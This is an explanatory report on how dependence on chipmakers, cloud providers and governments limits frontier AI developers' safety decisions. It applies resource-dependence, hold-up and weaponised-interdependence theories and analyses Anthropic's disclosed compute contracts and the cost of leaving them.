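# How chip supply, cloud contracts and national law limit the safety choices of frontier AI developers

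## What a frontier developer depends on, and whose laws reach it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do this in the United States. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the Chinese companies closest behind, and Mistral is the best-known European company. Training such a model takes many thousands of specialised chips running in sync for weeks or months, and answering customers' requests afterwards takes additional chips. The processing power of these chips and the data centres that house them is usually called compute.

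OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta own most of what they use, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Companies that own compute buy their chips from designers, who depend on a few factories, which in turn depend on a few makers of machines and memory. Each of these suppliers is subject to the law of at least one country.

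This matters for safety because a developer sometimes wants to give something up to lower a risk, for example by withholding a model that would help criminals break into computer systems. A supplier or a government can make that choice harder or impossible. If neither has done so, a developer that blames its dependence on them for not making the choice was simply unwilling to make it.

### From the lithography machine to the rented server

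Chipmakers use light to print the patterns of AI chips onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. ASML's *Our products* describes the technology as unique to the firm. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* gives a price of more than $200 million per machine and identifies no other supplier.

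China is trying hardest to build a substitute for ASML's EUV machines, and forecasts of its success differ. Analysts at the bank UBS compared patents and placed the Chinese programme roughly where ASML stood in 2004, fifteen years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. They expect no viable alternative within a decade. The market researcher TrendForce (2025), citing Reuters, describes a Chinese prototype, finished in early 2025, that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. The forecasts differ partly because making a first working chip is much easier than building a machine that a factory can run around the clock. One Chinese light source design produces about 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production sources.

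The machines go to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of the sales of specialised foundries in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones, not just AI chips. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% of a broader market in 2026 that includes companies manufacturing their own designs.

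TSMC has two challengers at the leading edge, Intel and Samsung. Both brought 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But these were laptop and phone processors, and the same report describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity. A designer leaving TSMC would face a further delay, because a chip's layout follows one foundry's design rules. Switching foundries means redoing much of the layout and then testing the result in production, which usually takes well over a year.

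A finished processor still has to go into a package with its memory. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a method it calls CoWoS. Zeng reports capacity targets of 125,000 wafers a month for CoWoS and 165,000 for the 3-nanometre process. Zeng also describes excess packaging orders going to other companies, so packaging is somewhat easier to place elsewhere than the chip itself.

The memory is high-bandwidth memory, with chips stacked close to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American firm Micron (rounded). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Buyers can therefore shift between the existing makers within a few quarters, at least when those makers have memory to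 sell. New capacity takes longer, and Counterpoint expects the main new memory factories to start production only in 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). In that Chinese news report, a Counterpoint analyst describes buyers as scrambling for supply rather than haggling over price.

Nvidia designs the chips that supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). Epoch AI tracks five important designers: Nvidia, Google with its TPU, Amazon with its Trainium, AMD, and Huawei in China. A developer that has written its software for one family of chips must adapt and retune it for another, which requires engineering time more than permission. Anthropic has done this work for Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium. This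 gives it some ability to switch, but Google and Amazon, which design two of the three, also rent it computing capacity.

Chips then need a building with electricity and cooling. Installing them is relatively quick. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that it took about three months to go from delivery to first revenue, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) points out that power lines, substations and permits take much longer, and the chips are useless without them. Many companies can build a data centre, but few own the chips inside. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

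Amazon, Microsoft and Google also took 67% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. That figure includes ordinary computing as well as AI. How quickly a developer can change provider depends on what it runs. Cruzes rates training as hard to move, because thousands of chips must stay synchronised within strict time limits, and rates answering users' requests as moderately portable. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that a customer that has fitted its data, security processes and staff skills to one provider may face substantial costs in leaving.

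Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of all operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The total is probably still under half when xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. A developer that lost one provider could in principle look for capacity in the rest, but much of it already serves its owners' advertising systems or other customers, and the price of an hour of chip time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

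*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measures concentration across the chain by counting business relationships found in more than 13,000 public documents. Compute and hardware was the most concentrated part. The data included 740 companies in this part, but their ties were as concentrated as if about 18 equal companies had shared them. The equivalent number was about 28 for AI models and about 38 for data. These counts don't measure market share, and they favour companies that journalists write about. The researchers think a measure weighted by revenue would probably show even more concentration.

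TSMC ranked furthest upstream in their network, but being far upstream gives a company little control over any single developer. ASML, for example, sells to chipmakers and has no say in whose models run on the chips. If it stopped shipping tomorrow, the machines already installed in data centres would keep working, and the shortage would affect everyone over the following years. A cloud provider is easier to replace than ASML, but it can act against one named customer at once. The clearest chokepoints, which have few providers and no quick substitute, are therefore a poor way to overrule one company's safety decision and work far better for a government that wants to hold back a whole country.

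### Four ways a state's law reaches a developer

The most familiar way for law to reach a developer is through its home state, where it has its legal seat and management. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations with headquarters in San Francisco, so they are subject to federal law, Delaware company law and Californian law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. These duties depend on a developer's size and the scale of its training runs, not on where it is incorporated, but California can easily enforce them against these two companies because their offices and staff are there. SB 53 also shows that law can require safety measures as well as obstruct them.

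The host state, where the machines stand, controls land, water and electricity. Irish data centres consumed 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and Ireland's regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage that matches the power they ask for (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). In Chile, an environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in February 2024 because the assessment had to take account of climate change and the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and announced a new one with air cooling. The Irish rule and the Chilean ruling affect how much compute a developer gets and when, but not what a model may do, and host-state law usually goes no further. However, a host state can physically enter the building, which matters for anything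 stored there.

Governments can also reach a developer through its suppliers. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can demand data that an American provider holds for a customer, even if the servers are abroad. A court in Virginia can therefore order an American cloud company to hand over files it stores in Frankfurt for a European developer. Further up the supply chain, governments mainly use export controls, which require permission to send goods or technology to certain countries. Since September 2024 the Dutch government, rather than Washington, has licensed exports of two older models of ASML's chipmaking machines, according to TNW. This licensing limits which chips a Chinese developer can buy, even if the developer has never dealt with ASML. American controls on the chips themselves work the same way.

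Finally, a state can regulate whatever its own residents buy. In October 2025 Britain's competition authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, under a 2024 act that lets it impose special rules on dominant firms. The decision covers Google's AI-generated search answers, even though the company is American. Cen and colleagues' dataset also contains a Munich court's finding that OpenAI infringed copyright in training GPT-4 and in the text the model produced. The EU's AI Act applies to models offered in the Union wherever their developer is based. A company can in theory escape all such rules by leaving the market. Leaving a small country is perhaps tolerable, but few developers could easily accept losing Europe. A government that is also a customer can press a developer through its purchases as well as its laws.

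The routes by which national laws reach a developer overlap. Suppose Anthropic uses Amazon's machines in Dublin to answer a request from a bank in Paris. American law applies to Anthropic and Amazon, Irish law to the data centre, and French and European law to the service. Moving the work to another Irish data centre would not change Anthropic's position under American law, and switching from Amazon to Google would still leave it with an American supplier. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, rely on American suppliers and have the United States as a large customer, and ending one of these ties leaves the others in place.

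### The safety choices, and how to tell whether dependence limited them

Disputes between developers, suppliers and governments turn on a handful of decisions:

- Refusing a use. A developer can forbid customers to apply its model to, say, mass surveillance. Most customers can only take their business elsewhere, while a government has other means of pressure.
- Delaying or limiting a release. The developer keeps a finished model back, or offers it only to selected users. Income has to wait, but the rent for compute does not.
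- Pausing training. Chips then stand idle at full cost unless somebody else takes them over. There is demand for spare capacity: in 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. But xAI was free to let its own building, and a developer that is itself a tenant may need its landlord's consent.
- Securing or publishing weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Secrecy depends partly on whoever operates the machines, and publication cannot be undone.
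- Reserving compute for safety research. Every chip used for this is missing from training or from paying customers, and the sacrifice grows when compute is scarce.

To establish whether dependence limited such a decision, it helps to ask what the developer wanted, who could stop it, what consequences it would have faced for defying them, and what it finally did.

A developer's intentions are the hardest thing to establish. A company has reason to blame its landlord or its government for something it would have done anyway, and just as much reason to present a forced retreat as a matter of principle. Policies and statements from before a dispute are therefore better evidence than later explanations. Whoever could stop the developer must be an identifiable actor with a specific power, such as a contract clause, a statute or control of the building. A large market share alone is not enough.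 The consequences of defiance include lost revenue, penalties and the time needed to find a replacement. What the developer did is a check on the other answers, because if it went ahead and survived, the choice was evidently possible.

A choice was impossible if somebody had the power to block it and no other supplier or jurisdiction offered an alternative in time. It was costly if an alternative existed at a price, and how much that limited the developer depends almost entirely on how high the price was. Even deep dependence doesn't explain why a developer didn't make a choice unless something indicates that the developer wanted to make it. The price of an alternative is often unknown because compute contracts are mostly secret. Even the dataset of Cen and colleagues leaves out private deals, and estimates have to rely on securities filings, court papers and leaks.

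## What political economy says about dependence

Most compute contracts are secret, so outsiders have to infer from other facts how much a supplier or a government could demand of an AI developer. Social scientists have built theories for such inferences since the 1940s, with children's friendships, coal contracts, taxes and wartime trade in mind. Each theory helps here only if its mechanism also applies to a company that trains AI models.

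### Between companies

The sociologist Richard Emerson objected to calling some people "powerful" as if power were a personal trait. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treats it as a property of a relation. A depends on B more if A badly wants something B can provide, and less if A can easily get it elsewhere, counting the cost of doing so. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson sets this power equal to B's dependence on A, and the same holds in the other direction:

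Pab = Dba, and Pba = Dab

A developer needs its cloud provider's machines, and the provider may need the developer's rent, but this mutual need does not free the developer from the provider's power. Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power over each other the power advantage, and the average of their dependence on each other the cohesion of the relation. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, a developer and a provider each depend on the other at 8. Neither has an advantage, but each could extract much more from the other than if both depended at 1.

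The weaker party in an unequal relation has four ways to even it out. It can want the good less, find another source, make the stronger party want more from it, or join forces with others so that the stronger party has fewer alternatives. A developer could train smaller models, sign with another provider, become a customer the provider needs to keep, or join other developers in insisting on common terms.

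Emerson distinguishes these four moves from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party revises its own values so that meeting the demand hurts less. His example is a young woman who loosens her moral views to keep the man she is dating. A developer that drops a restriction under pressure may likewise come to believe that it never needed it. Its later explanation would then be sincere, but it would still result from dependence, which is another reason to trust policies written before a dispute.

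If Emerson is right, then of two developers with equal bills at the same provider, the one that can switch providers sooner will keep a disputed safety policy more often. He did not specify how much each factor matters, so his theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. In two experiments he reports, people conformed more to a group when they cared about it and less when other groups accepted them. Emerson meant his theory to cover groups as well as individuals, but these experiments don't show that large companies behave the same way.

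Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied the idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory. They argue that an organisation depends more on a supplier the more important the resource is, the more discretion the supplier has over who gets it, and the fewer other sources there are. Discretion is the main factor they add to Emerson's account. A provider with a contractual duty to keep serving a customer has less power over that customer than a provider with the same market share and no such duty.

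Pfeffer and Salancik also list conditions that make an organisation likely to give in to a demand. One is that the party making the demand can see whether the organisation complied. A cloud provider can see that a customer's chips stand idle during a training pause, but it can't easily see whether busy chips are running safety tests or training the next product. The provider should therefore have more influence over a pause than over a developer's research priorities.

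Pfeffer and Salancik say managers also try to change the dependence itself. They buy a supplier, start a joint venture, invite the supplier's people onto the board or lobby for favorable rules. Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski tested part of this in a 2005 study of mergers between American companies in different industries. Mutual dependence made mergers more common, but a large imbalance made them rarer, presumably because the stronger side saw no reason to give up its advantage. A developer should likewise find it easier to form close ties with a supplier that also depends on it.

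In AI such ties often involve a conflict of interest. Marciniak notes that one company can be a developer's cloud provider, investor and competitor at the same time. It can reserve scarce processors for its own models, but as a shareholder it also gains when the developer grows. Marciniak also warns that universities relying on corporate cloud credits may drift away from replication and safety testing without anybody asking them to, though the evidence for this is thin. Marciniak cites a study of 171,394 computer-science papers, which found that large technology companies and elite universities gained ground as deep learning spread, partly because of unequal access to compute. The study covers who publishes and doesn't show that researchers chose topics to suit their sponsors. Resource dependence theory implies that frontier developers will spread their purchases across suppliers, or take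 suppliers on as shareholders, before they give up a safety choice.

Before signing a contract, a buyer can choose among competing suppliers. Afterwards it spends money on things that are useful only with the supplier it chose, such as software tuned to one family of chips, and the other suppliers are no longer equally good. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" and set it out most fully in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). No contract covers every future event, so a partner willing to exploit the gaps can demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

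Suppose a developer expects revenue of $1,000 million from a batch of rented machines. The rent is $600 million and adapting its software to the machines costs $300 million, leaving a profit of $100 million. After the developer has done the software work, the supplier uses a gap in the contract to ask for another $200 million. Another supplier would still charge $600 million, but most of the software work would be useless on its machines, and redoing it would cost $250 million.

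| $ million | Stay at the old rent | Stay and pay 200 more | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rent | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| New software work | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Left over | 400 | 200 | 150 |
| Left over after the original 300 | 100 | −100 | −150 |

The developer stays and pays, even though it now loses $100 million on the whole project and would not have signed if it had foreseen this. The supplier could have asked for almost $250 million, or almost $350 million if moving would also have interrupted the developer's service and cost it $100 million in sales.

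The supplier could also ask for something other than money, such as the removal of a restriction on how customers may use the model. The developer should then switch suppliers if it values the restriction at more than the cost of moving. If the restriction is worth $300 million to it and moving costs $250 million, it should move. Hold-up therefore makes a safety choice costly, but by no more than the cost of moving, unless no other supplier has capacity.

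Suppliers can suffer hold-up too. Marciniak distinguishes reusable infrastructure from assets whose value depends on one developer or one model architecture. He also notes that AI processors lose value faster than the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s internet boom. A supplier that builds for one customer will want protection, often a take-or-pay commitment that obliges the customer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the machines. Such a commitment makes a training pause more expensive for the developer.

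Economists dispute how common hold-up is in practice. Paul Joskow found in 1987 that American power companies and coal suppliers signed longer contracts when their investments tied them more closely together, as Williamson's theory implies. But Ronald Coase examined the historical record of the textbook case, General Motors' purchase of its car-body supplier Fisher Body, and concluded in 2000 that no hold-up had taken place. Economists had previously explained the purchase by saying that Fisher exploited its position in the 1920s. A supplier has good reason not to exploit one customer if its other customers are watching. If hold-up does affect AI developers, it should appear when they renew a contract, ask for more capacity, or face an event that the contract doesn't mention.

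### Between companies and governments

Charles Lindblom's "The Market as Prison" (1982) starts from the fact that governments in market economies can't order private companies to invest or hire. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises the argument with the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters might like the idea, but it could cause mass unemployment and drive capital abroad, so no party would do it. This punishment is automatic, because employers who cut jobs are protecting their businesses and need not intend to punish anybody. Lindblom had earlier described a "privileged position of business", and Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees it in the dealings between Elon Musk and Brandenburg's social democratic government over Tesla's factory.

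The sociologist Fred Block had worked out the mechanism in more detail in a 1977 essay, now available from Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Officials of any party need a functioning economy, because it brings in taxes and keeps voters content. Economic activity depends largely on private investment, which depends on what Block calls business confidence, the sum of investors' judgements about matters such as taxes, public order and growth.

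Block describes how this can bring down a reforming government. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency as soon as the government wins the election. If it presses on with its reforms, capital leaves the country and a monetary crisis follows. The government then imposes controls on prices and foreign exchange, which frighten domestic investors. Unemployment rises, goods run short, and the government loses its support. Block thinks it would fall even if no newspapers campaigned against it and none of its enemies conspired.

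He also says the mechanism fails in a major war, when the state controls capital flows and military production keeps the economy busy, and in a deep depression, when investors have little left to withdraw. Block adds in his 2020 epilogue for Jacobin that Franklin Roosevelt could take the United States off the gold standard in 1933 because investors knew of no safer country for their money. As in Emerson's theory, the investors had less power because they lacked a better alternative.

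Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested the logic of this theory with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* and concluded that it is false for policies already in force. With the right taxes and transfers, a government could divide consumption between wage earners and owners almost as it liked, and the owners would go on investing. But the same policies do reduce investment before they take effect, if investors expect them.

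How a tax affects investment depends on its type and its timing. Suppose an owner can spend $100 now or invest it at 10% and spend $110 next year. A 30% tax on investment returns cuts the gain from $10 to $7, which makes investing less attractive. If the government instead taxes the money owners take out to spend, at 30% in both years, the owner can spend $70 now or $77 next year. The owner is poorer but still gains 10% by waiting, and so has the same reason to invest. But if the owner knows that this tax won't start until next year, the choice is between $100 now and $77 later, and the owner will spend the money now.

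Owners may also be able to move their capital abroad. *Structural Dependence* (Coram, 1994) reports the common argument that this mobility narrows a government's choices. The argument seems plausible for data centres before construction, when a company can still compare countries, but much less plausible afterwards, when the building and its power lines can't move.

It is hard to establish whether governments behave as Lindblom and Block expect. Swank's *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* examined 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate tax burdens. Fear of losing more investment would produce this pattern, but so would harder lobbying in bad years or a sincere belief among ministers that tax cuts revive the economy. Block calls lobbying and shared belief "subsidiary"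 mechanisms and thinks that governments would be constrained even without them. Nobody can check this directly, because every capitalist country has lobbyists. The best available evidence would be records of officials dropping a policy because they feared it would reduce investment, before any company had complained.

Companies also need governments. According to a *New York Review of Books* review of Lindblom's earlier book *Politics and Markets*, one of his general rules is that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. An AI company needs building permits, enforceable contracts and sometimes export licences. A threat to invest elsewhere is weaker if the other country can't offer these.

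Lindblom and Block explain constraints on governments. Applied directly to AI, their theories imply that a government will hesitate to impose strict safety rules if it wants data centres and the jobs and taxes they bring. That hesitation would leave developers freer, and it can't explain why a developer would give up a safety measure of its own. To explain that, the theories would have to treat the developer as the government and its investors and suppliers as business, and this analogy needs an argument.

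*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a cycle in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes capable AI possible, capable AI may raise productivity, and expectations of higher productivity attract more finance. A developer that withholds its best model may weaken those expectations and find it harder to pay for its next machines, even if no investor has threatened it.

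Herrera also borrows the idea of structural power from the political economist Susan Strange, who defined it as the capacity to shape the framework within which others act. In AI, Herrera sees this power in control over finance, cloud platforms, supply chains and standards, among other things. Herrera has not tested this conceptual account on data.

The analogy has one important weakness. Block's investors are numerous and uncoordinated, so a government can't negotiate with them. A frontier developer may have only a handful of large investors and suppliers, and it can talk to all of them. It can explain a pause, offer compensation or look for shareholders who accept its policy. If an investor makes a demand, Emerson and Williamson explain the result better than Block. The analogy fits best if a developer raises money from many investors who constantly compare it with its competitors. On Block's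 account, such a developer would trim its safety plans before anybody objects. If Przeworski and Wallerstein's point about timing also applies, the developer would worry most about plans it has announced but not yet carried out.

### Between states

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman studied how Nazi Germany turned trade into influence over south-eastern Europe. A country that can interrupt trade has power over its partner if the partner gains a lot from the trade and would need much time and money to replace it. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2% of Germany's imports, so Germany could have stopped buying with little harm to itself. Businesses in the smaller country that depend on the trade will also press their own government to make concessions to maintain good relations.

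Countries that buy nearly all their advanced chips from American companies are in a similar position. Hirschman's theory implies that their developers will accept American conditions on how they use the chips, and will often urge their governments to do the same. But in 1978 Hirschman came to think he had overlooked a counterforce. The small country gives the relationship constant attention and works hard to loosen it, while the large country has many partners and pays little attention to each.

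Hirschman looked at pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that this misses the power that comes from networks. Large networks tend to develop hubs with far more connections than other points. A state can use a hub to collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders.

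Farrell and Newman compare two networks, SWIFT and the internet, to show that these conditions matter. Banks use SWIFT to send each other messages about international payments. If they agreed among themselves, the United States and its allies had the authority to obtain data from SWIFT and to exclude other countries' banks from it. On the internet, the United States could obtain data from the central companies without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman chose these cases to test whether their argument was plausible, and they mention global supply chains only as another area where it may hold.

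In AI, the United States has legal tools of both kinds. It can use the CLOUD Act to obtain data and export controls to cut foreign buyers off from chips. A foreign developer therefore faces a risk that even a friendly supplier can't remove. The theory is less useful for an American developer, because the US government can usually give it orders directly, without needing a hub.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, explains why a network is harder to leave than a single trading partner. A network such as SWIFT becomes more useful to each member as others join, so a bank that leaves loses contact with all of them. Chip supply is somewhat different, because chipmakers buy ASML's machines since nobody else can build them, whether or not other chipmakers use them. A good substitute would therefore free a buyer at once, whereas a new payment system is of little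 use until other banks join it. But Drezner also observes that technologies with very large fixed costs are generally less vulnerable to disruption. UBS analysts expect no Chinese alternative to ASML within a decade, and if they are right, this chokepoint will last for years.

There are two objections to the theory. First, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose views Farrell and Newman discuss, argue that global networks have several possible hubs, that asymmetries shrink over time, and that dependence runs in both directions. Second, a state that cuts others off harms its own exporters and gives its targets a reason to build alternatives. Drezner gives the example of China, which withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010. China apparently got what it wanted, but this weakened its power to coerce in the long run.

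Drezner is also concerned that states and scholars overuse the idea. American measures threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, an outcome the Trump administration had neither expected nor intended. Commentators call almost any economic pressure "weaponised". A country that buys from a single supplier is dependent, but Farrell and Newman's theory applies only if some state has both authority over a hub and a legal way to use it.

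Drezner also suggests that companies and smaller states join a network more readily if private firms run it and the central state has never abused it. American cloud companies long benefited from both conditions. The first time a government cut off a developer, other developers would therefore probably start looking for alternatives, even those developers it had never threatened.

### Leaving or protesting

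A developer that dislikes what a supplier or government asks of it can give in, leave or argue. Hirschman analysed leaving and arguing in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means taking one's business or membership elsewhere, and voice means trying to change things from within by complaining, bargaining or protesting. A complaint is more likely to work if the complainer could credibly leave. But easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality may be the first to leave.

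Hirschman observed that rail service in Nigeria stayed poor despite competition from lorries. The shippers who would have complained loudest had switched to road transport, and the railways could survive on public money without them. A threat to leave influences a supplier only if losing the customer would hurt it. While memory and chips are scarce, a cloud provider with other customers waiting may not be very concerned about losing one developer. The threat should be more effective if the provider has built a data centre for that developer alone.

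Exit from a home state is much harder. A developer would have to move its legal seat, its management and probably much of its staff, and an American developer would still have ties to American suppliers and customers. Hirschman's theory therefore implies that developers will use voice against their home state, for example by lobbying, speaking out in public or going to court. He also described loyalty, an attachment that keeps people from leaving and gives voice time to work. Loyalty could explain why a developer stays when it is able to leave, but an observer can easily mistake it for dependence. To tell the two apart, the observer would need to know whether the developer had seriously considered leaving and what it expected to lose by moving.

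### Five predictions

The theories lead to five predictions about frontier developers:

1. A developer that can move its work to another supplier within months will keep a disputed safety choice more often than one that can't, even if both spend equally large sums with their supplier. This follows from Emerson and from Pfeffer and Salancik. It is wrong if developers with ready alternatives give in just as often.

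2. Suppliers will press developers mainly at renewals, at requests for more capacity and after events that the contract doesn't cover, as Williamson's account of hold-up implies. Cases in which a supplier won concessions against the clear terms of a contract in force would count against it.

3. Developers that need fresh outside money will weaken or postpone safety measures before any investor or supplier asks them to, especially measures they have announced but not yet carried out. This is the analogy with Block and with Przeworski and Wallerstein, and it is the hardest prediction to test, because a developer that never wanted the measure would behave in the same way. Support would have to come from evidence that the developer wanted the measure and feared the financial reaction.

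4. A government will be able to stop a foreign developer only if it has authority over a company the developer can't quickly replace and a legal power that fits the purpose. If its law only lets it demand information, it will watch the developer without being able to cut it off. Changing suppliers will help the developer only if the new one is outside that government's reach. Farrell and Newman's theory would be in trouble if governments regularly stopped foreign developers without such authority.

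5. Developers will answer pressure from suppliers partly by leaving, and pressure from their home state almost entirely by voice. Because dependence runs both ways, a home state that needs a developer's models will also soften or withdraw its measures sooner than one that can easily buy from a competitor. A developer that moved abroad to escape its home state would contradict the first part, and a government that held out at great cost to itself would contradict the second.

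## Anthropic's compute contracts and what it would cost to leave them

Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to disclose the main terms of its compute contracts in an S-1, the registration statement that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before listing in the United States. It filed the S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. In the 10 November version, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion.

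Anthropic's accounts suggest that it could afford to stop training for three months despite its compute commitments, and that a longer halt would become expensive mainly because customers might leave.

### What each contract allows

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the main deals and the conditions for ending them. The table below follows that list except for Google's minimum, which the contract's first amendment raised from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). A material breach is a serious failure to do what the contract requires.

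| Supplier | Hardware | Amount, $ billion | Term | Anthropic's right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's TPU chips, leased | About 161.2 in rent | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | TPUs | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google leaves a material breach unrepaired |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
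| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least 110 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon leaves a material breach unrepaired |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to May 2033 | After an unrepaired breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | After missed delivery or availability targets, or an unrepaired breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About 41.3 | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure its site in time, otherwise after a breach or missed delivery |
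| AMD | AMD chips | Probably over 20 | From 2027 | Only if AMD leaves a material breach unrepaired |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic on the Google contract: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon contract has a similar clause.

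Amazon and SpaceX have similar totals in the table, but leaving Amazon would cost far more. If Anthropic spent its Amazon minimum at an even rate and left at the start of 2027, it would still owe about $103 billion over the nine years to 2036 and would get no machines for it. Those payments are worth roughly $70 billion today at a discount rate of 8.5%, which is about the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, according to the newsletter thezvi. Leaving SpaceX would mean paying for 90 days of notice, about $9.3 billion at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month.

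Amazon could use the $70 billion cost of leaving to demand a great deal from Anthropic, as the logic of hold-up suggests, but the contract also binds Amazon. Suppose Amazon refused to run Anthropic's Claude models until Anthropic dropped a restriction on their use. If that refusal counted as a material breach, Anthropic could leave without paying the rest. Whether it counted would depend on the contract's exact wording, including any clause that lets Amazon suspend service. Broadcom's leases clearly bind both sides, since neither can cancel except on default. Pfeffer and Salancik would see this as a limit on the supplier's discretion. SpaceX is the easiest supplier for Anthropic to leave or lose, because either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, and Elon Musk has spoken publicly of reclaiming the compute.

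Nscale and Lambda are much smaller cloud companies, and Anthropic can leave them if they fail to deliver. Lambda missed a lease deadline, so Anthropic may now end $34.9 billion of its contract, according to the analyst Nick Patience. Nscale is building in West Virginia in four stages, and Anthropic may drop any stage that arrives too late, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*. Nscale has no binding commitments for the money it needs, Sen reports in *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Warns It Needs More 'Financing' Amid $44.6B Anthropic Contract*. Anthropic can leave the contract if the financing misses a deadline, according to The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal*. These rights spare Anthropic from paying for machines that never arrive, but they are of little use in a dispute with a supplier whose machines are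 already running Claude.

### Why the published totals differ

News reports from September to November put Anthropic's commitments between $475 billion and $900.9 billion. The figures differ mostly because the reports counted different deals, and the totals can be reconstructed from the contracts.

Reuters' $518 billion came from a confidential September draft and is the sum of six deals, with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD, some of which Anthropic later enlarged. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds up the contracts with seven suppliers in the October version and gets $637 billion. Subtracting Broadcom's equipment leases leaves about $476 billion, which matches the Wall Street Journal's figure of $475 billion, cited in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Tom's Hardware started from the same seven suppliers, then added AMD and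 an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPUs that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $782 billion to $807 billion.

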